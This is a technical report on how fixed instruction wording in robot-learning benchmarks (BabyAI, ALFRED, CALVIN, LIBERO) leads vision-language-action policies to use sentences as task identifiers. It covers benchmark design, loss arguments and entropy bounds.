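# Instructions as Task Identifiers: How Fixed Wording in Training Data Affects Language-Conditioned Policies

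## What does it mean for a policy to use an instruction as a task identifier?

An instruction-conditioned policy is a learned rule for choosing the actions of a robot, or of an agent in a simulated world, based on what it observes and a sentence that says what to do. Researchers usually train and compare such policies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. The language in these benchmarks tends to be narrow. Some draw sentences from a small grammar, some collect them from human annotators, and some attach one fixed sentence to each task. If every test task already appeared in training under the same sentence, a policy can score well by telling the sentences apart, without using what they mean. Each sentence then works as a task identifier, which selects one task from a known list, and the policy may fail when a person asks for the same task in other words.

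### Policies, demonstrations and scores

In symbols, the policy is π(a | o, ℓ), the probability of taking action a given observation o and instruction ℓ. The observation is typically a camera image, often with readings from the robot's joints and gripper. The action is a small movement of the arm or a short sequence of movements. The policy selects new actions as the scene changes, while ℓ usually stays the same for the whole episode.

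Most of the policies in this field learn by behaviour cloning, which Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Language and Action*, describe as supervised learning on an expert's recorded behaviour. A person steers the robot through a task many times. For LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, supplied 50 such demonstrations per task. Training then adjusts the policy to make this sum small, over all demonstrations and all time steps t:

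Σ L( π(o_t, ℓ), a_t )

Here a_t is the action the person took at step t, and L measures how far the policy's output is from that action. The instruction lowers the loss only to the extent that it helps the policy predict the next action, and no term in the sum rewards interpreting the instruction correctly.

After training, researchers run the policy for many episodes and report its success rate, the share of episodes in which it completed the task. Liu and colleagues define completion by a goal predicate, a function from the state of the simulated world to 0 or 1, which might equal 1 when a drawer is open or a bowl is on a plate. Because the predicate depends only on that state, a robot that always turns on the stove succeeds whenever that is the task. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) makes the general point that success alone cannot establish whether a policy followed the instruction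 or inferred the task from the scene.

Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers take a network already trained on large amounts of images and text and train it further to output robot actions. One of the models that Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) examine in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* is OpenVLA, a Llama 2 language model with seven billion parameters that outputs actions as if they were words in its vocabulary. This design is attractive because a network trained on text containing both "stove" and "hob" might be expected to treat the two words alike when it moves an arm, but Watts and Cui (2026) find in *Rephrase Before You Act* that it often does not.

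This report uses four terms for the wording of instructions. A template is a fixed frame whose slots take words from a closed list, such as "put the [object] on the [place]". The training instruction is the exact sentence that accompanied a task's demonstrations. A paraphrase is a different sentence that asks for the same task in the same scene. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists paraphrases of "turn on the stove" that change the noun ("turn on the cooktop"), the verb ("fire up the stove") or the whole form of the request ("could you turn on the stove?"), including one that only hints at the task ("the stove is still off"). The definition includes the scene because two sentences that normally mean the same thing could ask for different things in a kitchen with both a gas hob and an electric hot plate. A free-form instruction is whatever a person chooses to say, not restricted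 to the words or frames of the training data.

People can direct a robot by writing a reward function or by showing it a picture of the finished state, though with a picture the robot must work out which features count. A sentence is supposed to state the goal explicitly, and Yao and colleagues list as one of its advantages that people can use it without knowing the underlying code. That advantage depends on the policy recovering the goal from whatever words the user picks. Li and colleagues observe that users will not phrase requests exactly as the training data did, and Watts and Cui conclude that non-experts cannot instruct a robot tied to particular wordings. They would have to use a fixed set of commands without knowing which commands it contains.

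### The lookup reading, stated exactly

Suppose training covered N tasks. A policy uses the instruction purely as a task identifier if there is a map k from sentences to the numbers 1 to N, and a set of N single-task policies π₁ to π_N, such that for every observation and every sentence

π(a | o, ℓ) = π_k(ℓ)(a | o).

A policy uses an instruction as a task identifier when it maps the sentence to one of N task numbers and the wording has no further effect on its behaviour. Any two sentences mapped to the same number therefore produce the same behaviour in the same scene, and the policy has at most N behaviours in a given scene. With ten tasks, an instruction of any length conveys at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

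Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) give a similar formula in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*. Their k(ℓ) picks the training instruction nearest to ℓ, by some distance between the network's representations of the two sentences. Their idealised policy also omits the observation, so the key alone selects a family of movements. They acknowledge that real policies are less rigid. When they moved a target object by 10 cm, an arm controlled by π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, followed it. The formula above therefore keeps o on the right-hand side.

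The nearest-neighbour version shows that any such k always returns a task from the list, even when none of them matches the instruction. In an example from Chen and colleagues, π0.5 is instructed to put a plate on the cabinet but instead carries out the bowl placement familiar from its training, with a clean grasp and a fluent motion.

Every robot that follows instructions has to choose the right task, and on the training instructions a correct k does what the designer wants. But the training data determine k only for the sentences they contain. On other sentences, k can make two kinds of error. It can give a paraphrase a different number from the original sentence, or give a request for something new the number of an old task. Chen and colleagues separate these errors by asking whether each change to an instruction alters the selected key and whether it alters the action that the task requires.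 Replacing "turn on the stove" with "switch on the hob" should alter neither. "Turn off the stove" differs from the original by one short word but requires a different action, so a key that tracks overlap in wording would get both new instructions wrong.

In *How to Instruct Your Robot*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) review instruction-conditioned policies including RT-2 and OpenVLA and write that in most of them language serves "primarily as a *task identifier*", with researchers varying the instruction but keeping the style of description fixed. They make this remark in a literature review and don't support it with measurements. Their main complaint is that a one-line label leaves out much about the scene and the motion that the robot could use. Liu and colleagues had already used the phrase in 2023 about an experiment on sentence embeddings (the lists of numbers by which a network represents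 a sentence), where they suspected that the embeddings did little more than tell tasks apart. In *MINERVA*, Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa (2026) reason that if an instruction only identifies one of LIBERO's 40 standard tasks, a number from 1 to 40 can replace it.

### Four policies in one kitchen

A robot might be trained on demonstrations of two tasks in a kitchen with a stove and a bowl, with the instructions "turn on the stove" and "move the bowl". This training could produce at least four quite different policies.

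| How the policy uses the sentence | "turn on the stove" | "switch on the hob" | "turn on the stove, then move the bowl" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Does whatever the scene favours | Does the same | Does the same |
| Narrow key: only training wordings open it | Turns on the stove | May move the bowl, or fumble | Does one of the two tasks at best |
| Broad key: many wordings open it | Turns on the stove | Turns on the stove | Does one of the two tasks |
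| Combines its parts | Turns on the stove | Turns on the stove, if "hob" is a part it can interpret | Does both, in order |

A policy that ignores the sentence satisfies π(a | o, ℓ) = π(a | o). It can still score well if the scene gives the task away. Perhaps the bowl stood in the sink in every stove demonstration and on the counter in every bowl demonstration. *LangForce* (2026) reports how far this can go: on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, a model that received only visual input in training reached 44.6% success, against 47.8% for a model that also received the instructions. *APT* (2026) splits the policy by Bayes' rule in a way that shows where the sentence drops out:

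π(a | o, ℓ) ∝ π(a | o) · p(ℓ | o, a)

The factor π(a | o) describes what the policy would do if it saw the scene but no instruction. The factor p(ℓ | o, a) measures how well the instruction fits a given action in that scene. The instruction has no influence if p(ℓ | o, a) is the same for every action, and little influence if π(a | o) already puts nearly all its weight on one action.

A policy with a narrow key does respond to the sentence. It turns on the stove or moves the bowl according to which training instruction it receives, even when both tasks start from an identical scene. On wordings outside the training data, k is unreliable. In the extreme case every unfamiliar sentence fails, but trained networks need not reach that extreme. They may succeed on one rewording and fail on a similar one, as when Watts and Cui found that π0.5 was reliable for "switch on the stove" but almost useless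 for "switch on the hot plate".

A broad key has the same formula as a narrow one. Only k changes, and it now gives all the paraphrases of a task the same number. This would be enough for many purposes. Sendai and colleagues point out that a robot's set of tasks is typically fixed once it is deployed, and a user with a fixed set of jobs loses nothing if the robot treats each request as a choice from a list, provided that it chooses correctly. The last column of the table shows the limit. Both halves of "turn on the stove, then move the bowl" are on the list but the whole is not, so k has to return the number of a task other than the one requested.

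Combining parts is a stronger ability, and *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) defines it precisely. The paper treats a task as a fixed sequence of operations, such as picking and then placing, with an entity for each, such as the object to pick and the plate to place it on. A skill is one operation together with its entity. The test is whether a policy can carry out combinations that are absent from the demonstrations when the demonstrations contain every skill those combinations require. For example, ten objects and ten destinations make 100 possible tasks, and ten well-chosen tasks are enough to demonstrate all twenty skills. A policy that uses the ten instructions for those tasks as lookup keys has no way to perform the other ninety.

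In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Li (2025) describes how a policy may succeed at putting the cream cheese in the bowl and at putting the bowl on top of the cabinet, yet fail to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. On 20 tasks of this kind, π0, the predecessor of π0.5, succeeded 9% of the time. Li then recorded the network's internal states during familiar tasks and fed them back in as a blend that shifted from one task to the other during the episode, which raised success to 83%. The network evidently had the movements it needed, but the new instruction did not trigger them in the right combination. *AC-VLA* (2026) similarly attributes such failures to policies tying whole task descriptions to particular trajectories.

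A compound instruction like the one in the kitchen example tests the ability to combine tasks only if it was absent from training. If the robot had seen demonstrations labeled "turn on the stove, then move the bowl", that sentence could serve as a third task identifier. A policy that can combine tasks also may not tolerate rewording. It might chain the two tasks in either order and still fail when "stove" is replaced with "hob", because it recognizes each task only by the wording in the training data.

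Whether a policy uses the instruction can also depend on the scene. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant of OpenVLA, ignored the instruction where the layout of the scene predicted the task. In LIBERO-Goal, a group of ten tasks that share one scene, the layout doesn't predict the task, so the instruction is the only cue. A high score there shows that the policy uses the instruction. But if the test repeats the training instructions word for word, the score doesn't show whether the policy uses a narrow key, uses a broad key, or combines parts.

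## How was the language in BabyAI, ALFRED, CALVIN and LIBERO made?

A high score is hard to interpret without knowing who wrote the test sentences and whether they appeared in the policy's training data. BabyAI, ALFRED, CALVIN and LIBERO differ on both points. Each is "templated" in some part, but which part varies. A program generates BabyAI's instructions from a grammar, while people wrote those in ALFRED and CALVIN. LIBERO has one instruction per task, used in both training and testing.

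### BabyAI: a grammar with 31 words

BabyAI is a platform for training agents in a gridworld, a simulated grid of cells containing doors, keys, balls and boxes. At each step the agent sees the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it and an instruction such as "open the yellow door and go to the key behind you". In *BabyAI*, Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) call the instruction language Baby Language. They preferred it to human text because it let them control what every sentence means and generate as much data as they needed.

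The grammar builds a sentence in four steps:

- A description has an article, an optional colour, a noun and an optional location, as in "the red ball on your left".
- A clause is "go to", "pick up" or "open" followed by a description, or "put" one thing "next to" another. Only a door can follow "open", and a door cannot follow "pick up" or "put".
- A group is one clause, or two clauses with "and" between them.
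- A sentence is one group, or two groups with "then" or "after you" between them.

BabyAI's instructions use two articles, six colours, four nouns and four location phrases. With the verbs and connecting words, the vocabulary comes to 31 words.

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues give the number of possible instructions as 2.48 × 10¹⁹, and the rules above reproduce it. Because colour and location are optional, each noun has 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 descriptions, which makes 280 for all four nouns and 210 without doors. The number of clauses is then

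280 (go to) + 210 (pick up) + 70 (open) + 210 × 280 (put) = 59,360

A group can be any clause or any ordered pair of clauses, so there are 59,360 + 59,360² ≈ 3.52 × 10⁹ groups. Either of two connectors can join a pair of groups, which gives 2 × (3.52 × 10⁹)² ≈ 2.48 × 10¹⁹ combinations.

Almost all of these instructions are four clauses long. The total is huge because the options for each clause multiply, not because there are many ways to ask for the same thing. An agent trained on Baby Language never encounters "grab", "fetch" or "crate". The grammar allows some paraphrases. "Open the door, then go to the key" asks for the same thing as "go to the key after you open the door", and "the ball" and "the red ball" pick out the same object if the scene has only one ball. But these paraphrases change the word order or the amount of detail, and each action still has only one verb.

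Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues argue that their language is "richer and more complete" than the instruction templates of earlier work because the grammar comes with a meaning for every sentence it can produce. A program called the verifier uses those meanings to check whether the agent has carried out the instruction. For "go to a red door", any red door counts. The instructions also leave out steps, so an agent told to open a locked door may first need to find a key that the instruction doesn't mention. Each single clause still follows a template, such as "put [object] next to [object]". The grammar adds a way to combine clauses and an exact meaning for the result.

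How much of this language an agent needs depends on the level. Each of BabyAI's 19 levels generates random pairs of a starting scene and an instruction. In the easiest, GoToObj, the agent has to reach the only object in a room, and Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues note that it can do this without understanding any language. Their list of the abilities each level requires also includes no language ability for three other levels. In one of these, GoToRedBall, the target is always a red ball among other objects. GoToLocal adds only the need to understand which object the instruction names, and agents needed about three times as many demonstrations to reach 99% success on it as on GoToRedBall (149,000 to 193,000, against 50,000 to 62,000). Some of that increase may come from having to recognise more kinds of target.

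A scripted bot supplies BabyAI's demonstrations. It receives each instruction already parsed and carries it out, so every demonstration comes with the sentence that produced it. For their main results, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained an agent on a million demonstrations per level and measured its success on 512 episodes of the same level, with no separate set of test sentences. On GoToLocal, where an instruction has one clause and no location phrase, the grammar allows at most 56 sentences. An agent trained on a million demonstrations will have seen practically all of the sentences in use thousands of times.

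On BossLevel, which draws on the whole language, a million demonstrations cover at most one in 25 trillion possible sentences. The agent still completed 77% of the level's missions. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert et al., 2020) raised this to 90.4% by changing the network and its visual input, but not the language. An agent that had only memorized whole sentences could hardly do this, unless most of the level consists of short instructions that recur. Success on BossLevel is some evidence that the agent uses the parts of a sentence, though it has met all of those parts in training.

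### ALFRED: human wording for seven types of chore

In *ALFRED*, an agent carries out household chores in 120 furnished rooms of the AI2-THOR simulator. Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019) defined the chores before collecting the language. There are seven types of chore. In three, the agent puts an object, two objects of the same kind, or a stack of two different objects somewhere. In three others, it cleans, heats or cools an object before putting it somewhere. In the last, it examines an object under a lamp.

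A specific task fills in the parameters of a type, for example {Heat & Place, potato, counter top, Kitchen 8}. The parameters come from fixed lists, which include 58 object classes and 26 receptacle classes. Shridhar and colleagues used 2,685 combinations. For each one, a planning program with complete knowledge of the room produced three demonstrations from different starting positions, 8,055 in total. They also chose combinations to make the mix of tasks more balanced, so that an agent would gain less by ignoring the language and always performing a common task.

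Up to this point the data are at least as templated as BabyAI's, but the agent receives text that people wrote instead of the parameters. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, watched a video of each demonstration and wrote instructions telling a "smart robot" how to do the same. They wrote one instruction for each marked segment of the video and one sentence summarising the goal, which together make up a directive. At least three workers described each demonstration, producing 25,743 directives in total, or between nine and ten for each combination of parameters.

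In one demonstration the agent takes a cloth from a rack in a bathroom, rinses it in the sink and puts it back. Three workers summarised the goal in these words:

- "Wash the pink towel on the shelf, put it back on the shelf."
- "Clean a red cloth."
- "Put a clean rag on the top shelf of a barred rack."

The workers chose three different nouns for the object and disagreed about its colour. The second sentence leaves out where the cloth should end up, so an agent would have to get this from the step-by-step instructions. Because it asks for less, it isn't strictly a paraphrase of the other two. Other sets are more uniform. For a demonstration with a potato, all three workers told the robot to "put" or "place" a cooked slice or piece of potato on the counter.

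Shridhar and colleagues then had other workers compare the three directives for each demonstration without seeing the video. If a majority judged that one directive described different actions from the others, the researchers discarded it and asked for a new one. The rejected directives typically named the wrong object, such as an egg instead of a potato, or gave a wrong direction. This check did not remove differences in vocabulary and detail. Five people later attempted 100 of the test tasks with a keyboard and mouse and succeeded on 91% of them, so the directives evidently contain enough information for a person to complete most tasks.

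ALFRED's validation and test directives all describe demonstrations outside the training set, and about half are set in rooms that don't appear in training. Their wording is new in the sense that workers wrote it separately, though two workers may well write the same short goal. The chores are of the same seven types as those in the training set.

Because the chores follow so few patterns, an agent can sometimes complete part of one without language. Shridhar and colleagues replayed the expert's actions up to a given step, then let the agent attempt that step. In familiar rooms, an agent trained without language scored 87% on heating, while one with the full directive scored 85%. Heating means operating a microwave whatever the object is, and microwaves look much alike across kitchens. But for walking to the right place, the agent without language scored 28% and the one with the directive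 scored 49%. These single-step scores are more informative than the whole-task scores, because none of the 2019 agents completed more than 4% of whole tasks in the test.

### CALVIN: a program attaches 400 sentences to recorded play

CALVIN is a benchmark for a simulated robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a light switch, a button and three coloured blocks. To collect the data, Mees, Hermann and colleagues (2022) had three people move the arm by remote control for a total of 24 hours. These people knew nothing about the tasks to come, and their only guideline was to explore without dropping objects from the table.

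CALVIN has 34 tasks, each defined by a change between the first and last frame of a recording. The drawer counts as open, for instance, if it has moved out by at least 10 cm. This lets a program search the recordings for stretches in which someone happened to complete a task. Mees and colleagues collected over 400 sentences from crowd workers, about a dozen per task, and the program labels each stretch with a sentence for its task. They labelled only 1% of the data, to imitate a situation in which nobody can annotate everything a robot records.

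Mees and colleagues also report 20,000 language directives, but these labels are drawn from about 400 sentences, so each sentence must be used about 50 times on average. Each of ALFRED's 25,743 directives was written separately for one demonstration, so the two counts measure different things.

The sentences vary in form. For one task they include both "slide the door to the left" and "grasp the door handle, then slide the door to the left". But the program matches sentences to tasks, not to particular recordings, so the extra detail may be wrong. One sentence specifies a rotation of 90 degrees, while the program accepts any rotation above 60. The guide to the benchmark's code, also by Mees, Hermann and colleagues, describes an option that gives each training sequence a different sentence from the same task's list. This option treats the sentences in a list as interchangeable, and once a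 policy has identified the task, the rest of the wording hardly helps it predict the recorded movement.

Mees and colleagues provide each sentence as a ready-made embedding from MiniLM, a small language model trained on general text such as Wikipedia. MiniLM turns a sentence of any length into a list of 384 numbers. A policy that receives these numbers has some chance of handling unfamiliar words, since MiniLM was trained on far more text than the 400 sentences. However, sentences with different meanings can have similar embeddings. In tests of a first policy on CALVIN, the arm sometimes made the right movement with the wrong block, confusing red and blue. Mees and colleagues point out that language models embed sentences with those two words similarly. Colour is important in CALVIN because 21 of the 34 tasks specify a red, blue or pink block.

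None of CALVIN's test sentences occurs in the training data. They describe the same 34 tasks in new ways, so CALVIN tests paraphrases by design. Mees and colleagues do not state how many test sentences each task has. If a task has only one, its score depends heavily on how easy that sentence is.

Mees and colleagues also took care to keep the arm's starting position from revealing the task. In their harder evaluation, a policy has to follow five instructions in a row, and the arm starts each sequence in a neutral pose. In the simpler evaluation of single tasks, the arm starts where it was at the beginning of a recorded example, and a gripper already next to the drawer is a strong hint. A policy with a fixed camera and a gripper camera succeeded on 51.8% of single tasks but on only 34.4% of first instructions from the neutral pose. The mix of tasks differs between the two evaluations, so position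 may not account for the whole gap, but after examining the policy's behaviour, they concluded that it relied on the initial position.

### LIBERO: one sentence per task

Liu and colleagues designed LIBERO to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another and should benefit from what it already knows. One clear sentence per task was enough for their research questions, which concerned matters such as task order and network design. LIBERO's instructions are the most literally templated of the four benchmarks, because Liu and colleagues took common phrasings from the annotations of Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activities, and inserted the names of objects available in the simulator.

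All demonstrations of a task come with the same sentence, and the policy receives that sentence again in the test. Sendai and colleagues describe the standard evaluation as reusing the training scenes, tasks and instructions. Only details such as the objects' exact starting positions vary.

LIBERO has 130 tasks, of which the standard evaluation covers 40, in four suites of ten:

- In LIBERO-Spatial, every task is to move a black bowl onto a plate, and the sentences differ only in where the bowl stands.
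- In LIBERO-Object, every task is to put a grocery item in a basket, and the sentences differ only in the name of the item.
- In LIBERO-Goal, the suite with a single shared scene, the sentences differ in the action, the object or the destination.
- LIBERO-Long, also known as LIBERO-10, has longer tasks with more than one stage, in a variety of scenes.

A policy needs only a small part of each instruction to tell the tasks in a suite apart. In LIBERO-Object, for example, the ten instructions differ only in the name of the item.

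The remaining 90 tasks form LIBERO-90. Sendai and colleagues counted only 74 distinct sentences in it, so at least 17 tasks share their sentence with another task. The same request can occur in more than one scene. In those cases the instruction only partly identifies the task, and the policy also has to look at the scene.

### Which part of each benchmark is narrow?

The four benchmarks restrict language in different ways, so calling them all "templated" is imprecise. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues use "templates" to describe earlier work that they wanted to improve on, and Shridhar and colleagues use it for the artificial sentences in earlier AI2-THOR studies. ALFRED uses templates for its chores but not for its sentences. People wrote CALVIN's sentences, and a program attaches them to the data. LIBERO's sentences do come from templates, but the tighter restriction is that each task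 keeps only one sentence, even though a template can produce many.

| | BabyAI | ALFRED | CALVIN | LIBERO (standard suites) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the sentences | A program following a grammar | Online workers describing each demonstration | Crowd workers describing each task | Phrasings from video annotations, with object names inserted |
| Tasks | 19 levels, with up to 59,360 different clauses | 2,685 combinations of parameters, in seven types | 34 | 40 |
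| Sentences | 2.48 × 10¹⁹ possible | 25,743 directives | Over 400 | One per task |
| Link to the demonstrations | A bot carries out each generated instruction | Each directive describes one demonstration | A program detects the task and attaches a sentence for it | All demonstrations of a task have the same sentence |
| Test sentences | Repeats on simple levels, mostly new among long instructions | Written separately for other demonstrations | New wordings of the training tasks | The training instructions |
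| Main narrowness | Words | Underlying goals | Underlying goals, and to a lesser degree sentences per task | Sentences per task, and also words and goals |

Each benchmark leaves a different kind of request untested because its language is narrow in a different way. A BabyAI agent may follow a long instruction it has never seen, but the word "sphere" in "go to the red sphere" is outside its vocabulary. ALFRED's standard test includes unusual nouns but covers only seven types of chore, so it doesn't test a request such as folding the towel. CALVIN tests new sentences, but only for the 34 tasks in its training data. In LIBERO, changing even one word of an instruction goes beyond the standard test.

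## Why does training on fixed wording produce a lookup key?

Neither training on LIBERO nor its standard test requires a policy to handle any sentence other than the training instructions. The behaviour-cloning loss used in training depends only on how the policy responds to the sentences in the data.

### The loss covers only the training sentences

Suppose there are N tasks with training instructions ℓ₁ to ℓ_N, and Dₙ is the set of demonstrations for task n. If L is the negative log-likelihood, a common choice, the average loss is

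J(π) = (1/N) Σₙ E[ −log π(a | o, ℓₙ) ], with (o, a) drawn from Dₙ

The term −log π is small when the policy assigns high probability to the action the person took. Liu and colleagues write the loss with the task in place of the sentence. This makes no difference in LIBERO's standard suites, because each task has a single sentence.

The loss formula contains only the sentences ℓ₁ to ℓ_N, so two policies that behave the same on those sentences have the same loss, even if one responds to "switch on the hob" by turning on the stove and the other by picking up a bowl. A lookup policy can therefore match the loss of any policy π, even one that interprets every English instruction correctly. To construct it, let πₙ(a | o) = π(a | o, ℓₙ), and let k map each ℓₙ to n and every other sentence to an arbitrary index. The resulting policy fits the definition of a pure task identifier and has the same loss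 as π.

It also has the same expected score on the standard test. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *LIBERO-PRO* that a test so close to the training data may overestimate how well a model generalises.

This proves that training on fixed wording permits a lookup key, but not that training produces one. The values of k on new sentences depend on the network's architecture, its initial weights, and the patterns it learns first, so they must be determined by experiment.

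### Nine words are enough for LIBERO-Goal

A crude key can get every training sentence right. The rule below handles the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions, as Kim and colleagues list them. It searches the sentence for one word at a time, in the order shown, and stops at the first match.

| Word in the sentence | Task selected |
|---|---|
| "turn" | Turn on the stove |
| "push" | Push the plate to the front of the stove |
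| "cheese" | Put the cream cheese in the bowl |
| "rack" | Put the wine bottle on the rack |
| "middle" | Open the middle drawer of the cabinet |
| "inside" | Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside |
| "bottle" | Put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet |
| "stove" | Put the bowl on the stove |
| "plate" | Put the bowl on the plate |
| none of these | Put the bowl on top of the cabinet |

The order of the checks matters because some words occur in several instructions. "Stove" occurs in three, but checking for "turn" and "push" first identifies two of them. The rule identifies all ten tasks correctly, so with a competent controller for each task, it would score as well on LIBERO-Goal as a policy that understood every word.

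"Switch on the hob" contains none of the nine words the rule checks for, and the robot puts the bowl on top of the cabinet. For "switch on the stove", the rule matches "stove", and the robot puts the bowl on the stove. When told to "turn off the stove", the robot turns it on. The rule gets "turn on the hob" right, but only because the instruction contains the verb it checks for.

Many other rules would identify the task nearly as well. Even counting letters would distinguish all but two of the ten instructions, "put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate", which both have 20 letters. Kim and colleagues point out that each object in LIBERO-Goal has one name throughout the ten instructions. The demonstrations therefore give no evidence that people call a stove anything else.

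Real networks don't follow this exact rule. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar tested OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal tasks with original and altered instructions. The policy completed the requested task in 97% of episodes with the original sentence, and equally often with a paraphrase. With only the content words left, which would hardly affect the keyword rule, it succeeded in 74%. The policy therefore tolerated paraphrasing better than the rule would, but was more sensitive to missing function words. But it did default to one habitual task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it, when given gibberish or an empty string.

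### Why BabyAI rewards more than keywords

Keyword matching would fail on BabyAI's harder levels. "Put the red ball next to the green box" and "put the green ball next to the red box" contain the same words but describe different tasks, so the agent must use word order. No two LIBERO-Goal instructions consist of the same words, so a policy can tell them apart without using word order.

Memorising whole sentences isn't practical either, because Baby Language has far too many of them. Improving how the network handles "red" everywhere lowers the loss on every demonstration that mentions the word, while memorising one long sentence usually lowers the loss on only one demonstration. Training on such data should therefore favour policies that combine words. This argument about which policies are easiest to learn is not a proof, but the BossLevel results are consistent with it.

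The argument about the loss also applies to individual words. No demonstration contains "sphere", so the agent's response to that word doesn't affect the loss. The agents of Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues used a recurrent network (one that processes a sentence word by word) with no earlier training on text, so they had no way to learn that a sphere is a ball.

### How much can the sentence add to the scene?

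Even on the training sentences, information theory limits how far the instruction can help a policy predict the action. The conditional mutual information I(a; ℓ | o) measures how much the sentence reduces uncertainty about the action once the observation is known. It satisfies

I(a; ℓ | o) = H(ℓ | o) − H(ℓ | o, a) ≤ H(ℓ | o)

where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. If each task has one sentence of its own, the sentence and the task determine each other, so H(ℓ | o) equals H(task | o). At the start of a LIBERO-Goal episode, ten equally likely tasks share the scene and the limit is log₂(10) = 3.32 bits. When the scene already identifies the task, the limit is zero.

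The limit also falls during an episode. Once the gripper holds the wine bottle, only two of the ten tasks remain possible, so the instruction can provide at most 1 bit. Once it holds the cream cheese, the instruction provides no further information. So the instruction does little to reduce the loss for most frames of most demonstrations.

*LangForce* calls the extreme case "information collapse" and argues that it is common, because people usually record one task many times in one scene. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, derive what follows for the loss. They assume that H(ℓ | o) is at most some small number ε. The lowest possible loss is H(a | o, ℓ) for a policy that uses the instruction and H(a | o) for one that ignores it, and

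H(a | o, ℓ) ≤ H(a | o) ≤ H(a | o, ℓ) + ε

Ignoring the instruction therefore raises the loss by at most ε. Xu and colleagues prove this inequality, but they assume ε is small rather than measuring it. They also conclude that training will produce a policy that ignores language, because such a policy is simpler. The inequality doesn't imply this, because a policy that uses the instruction can have a loss at least as low.

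A small ε can also be misleading, because it is an average over frames. Suppose the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks were indistinguishable only in the first 2 of 150 frames. The average would be about 0.04 bits per frame, yet a policy without the sentence would choose the wrong task nine times out of ten.

*LangForce* tests the account by training a VLA on all four standard suites with the instructions hidden, which measures how well a policy can perform using the scene alone. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) instead gave an empty string to VLAs that had trained with instructions. The table gives success rates from both experiments.

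| Suite | *LangForce*: trained with instructions | *LangForce*: trained without | Grant and colleagues: OpenVLA-OFT, empty instruction | Grant and colleagues: π0.5, empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 5.8% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 58.0% | 55.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 96.0% | 31.6% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | not reported | 56.6% |

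The models trained without instructions behave as the calculation predicts. They need the instruction on LIBERO-Goal and hardly anywhere else. The 9.8% success rate there is about what a policy would score by always doing the same task. The policies trained with instructions fit the prediction less well. On LIBERO-Spatial, the scene alone is enough for about 90% success, yet both policies fall below 60% without the instruction. The most extreme case is SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters. Grant and colleagues found that it succeeded in 89.2% of LIBERO-Object episodes with the correct instruction and in none of 500 with an empty one.

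The entropy limits how much a policy needs the instruction, but a trained network may rely on the instruction far more than it needs to. SmolVLA learned to depend completely on an instruction that added almost no information, so *LangForce* goes too far in saying that a limit near zero prevents a model from learning this dependence.

Xie and Alanwar found similar evidence when they fine-tuned OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square painted in the corner of every training image, using a different colour for each task. The image alone then identified the task, so the instruction was redundant. But when the square and the instruction disagreed, the policy still followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, against 93% for a policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy carried out the task indicated by the square only 7 to 8% of the time. They argue that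 the pretrained model could already use language to fit the data, so it didn't need to learn the colours. When either of two cues is enough to identify the task, the network relies on the one it can use sooner, which can't be determined from the entropies.

Even when a policy needs the sentence to identify the task, the exact wording may add nothing. *CT-VAM* (2026) expresses this as the information the raw sentence still provides about the next action once the intended task and the current observation are known. This quantity is exactly zero in LIBERO's standard suites, where the task fixes the sentence, and should be close to zero in CALVIN, where a program attaches sentences by task. ALFRED's directives can carry extra information, such as the route the agent took, so of these three benchmarks, it is the one where a policy can gain the most from using the wording for more than identifying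 the task.

### Shortcuts from pooled datasets

A similar problem occurs with large training sets. Open X-Embodiment is a collection of more than a million robot episodes that many laboratories recorded separately. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to test three policies trained on this collection. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection.

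Xing and colleagues explain this as shortcut learning, the use of features that are irrelevant to the task but happen to predict it in training. Let u be a relevant factor, such as the target object, and v an irrelevant one, such as the camera angle. Within each part of the dataset, u and v are independent. If the parts don't overlap, though, the camera angle reveals which part an image comes from, and this in turn narrows down the task. Xing and colleagues call the separation into such islands fragmentation. For two equally large parts with nothing in common, they prove that

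2 I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies of u and v within each part. With one task and one angle per part, C = 0 and the ratio is 1, so the angle gives the task away completely. With four equally likely tasks and one angle per part, C = 4 and the ratio is one half. The angle still carries a full bit about the task, but the policy now has to choose among four tasks after using it.

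They also give an upper bound that falls to zero as the parts come to share all their tasks and angles. As stated, this bound needs a further condition, because u and v can remain correlated when it is zero. This happens if both parts contain the same two tasks and the same two angles, but in proportions of nine to one in one part and one to nine in the other.

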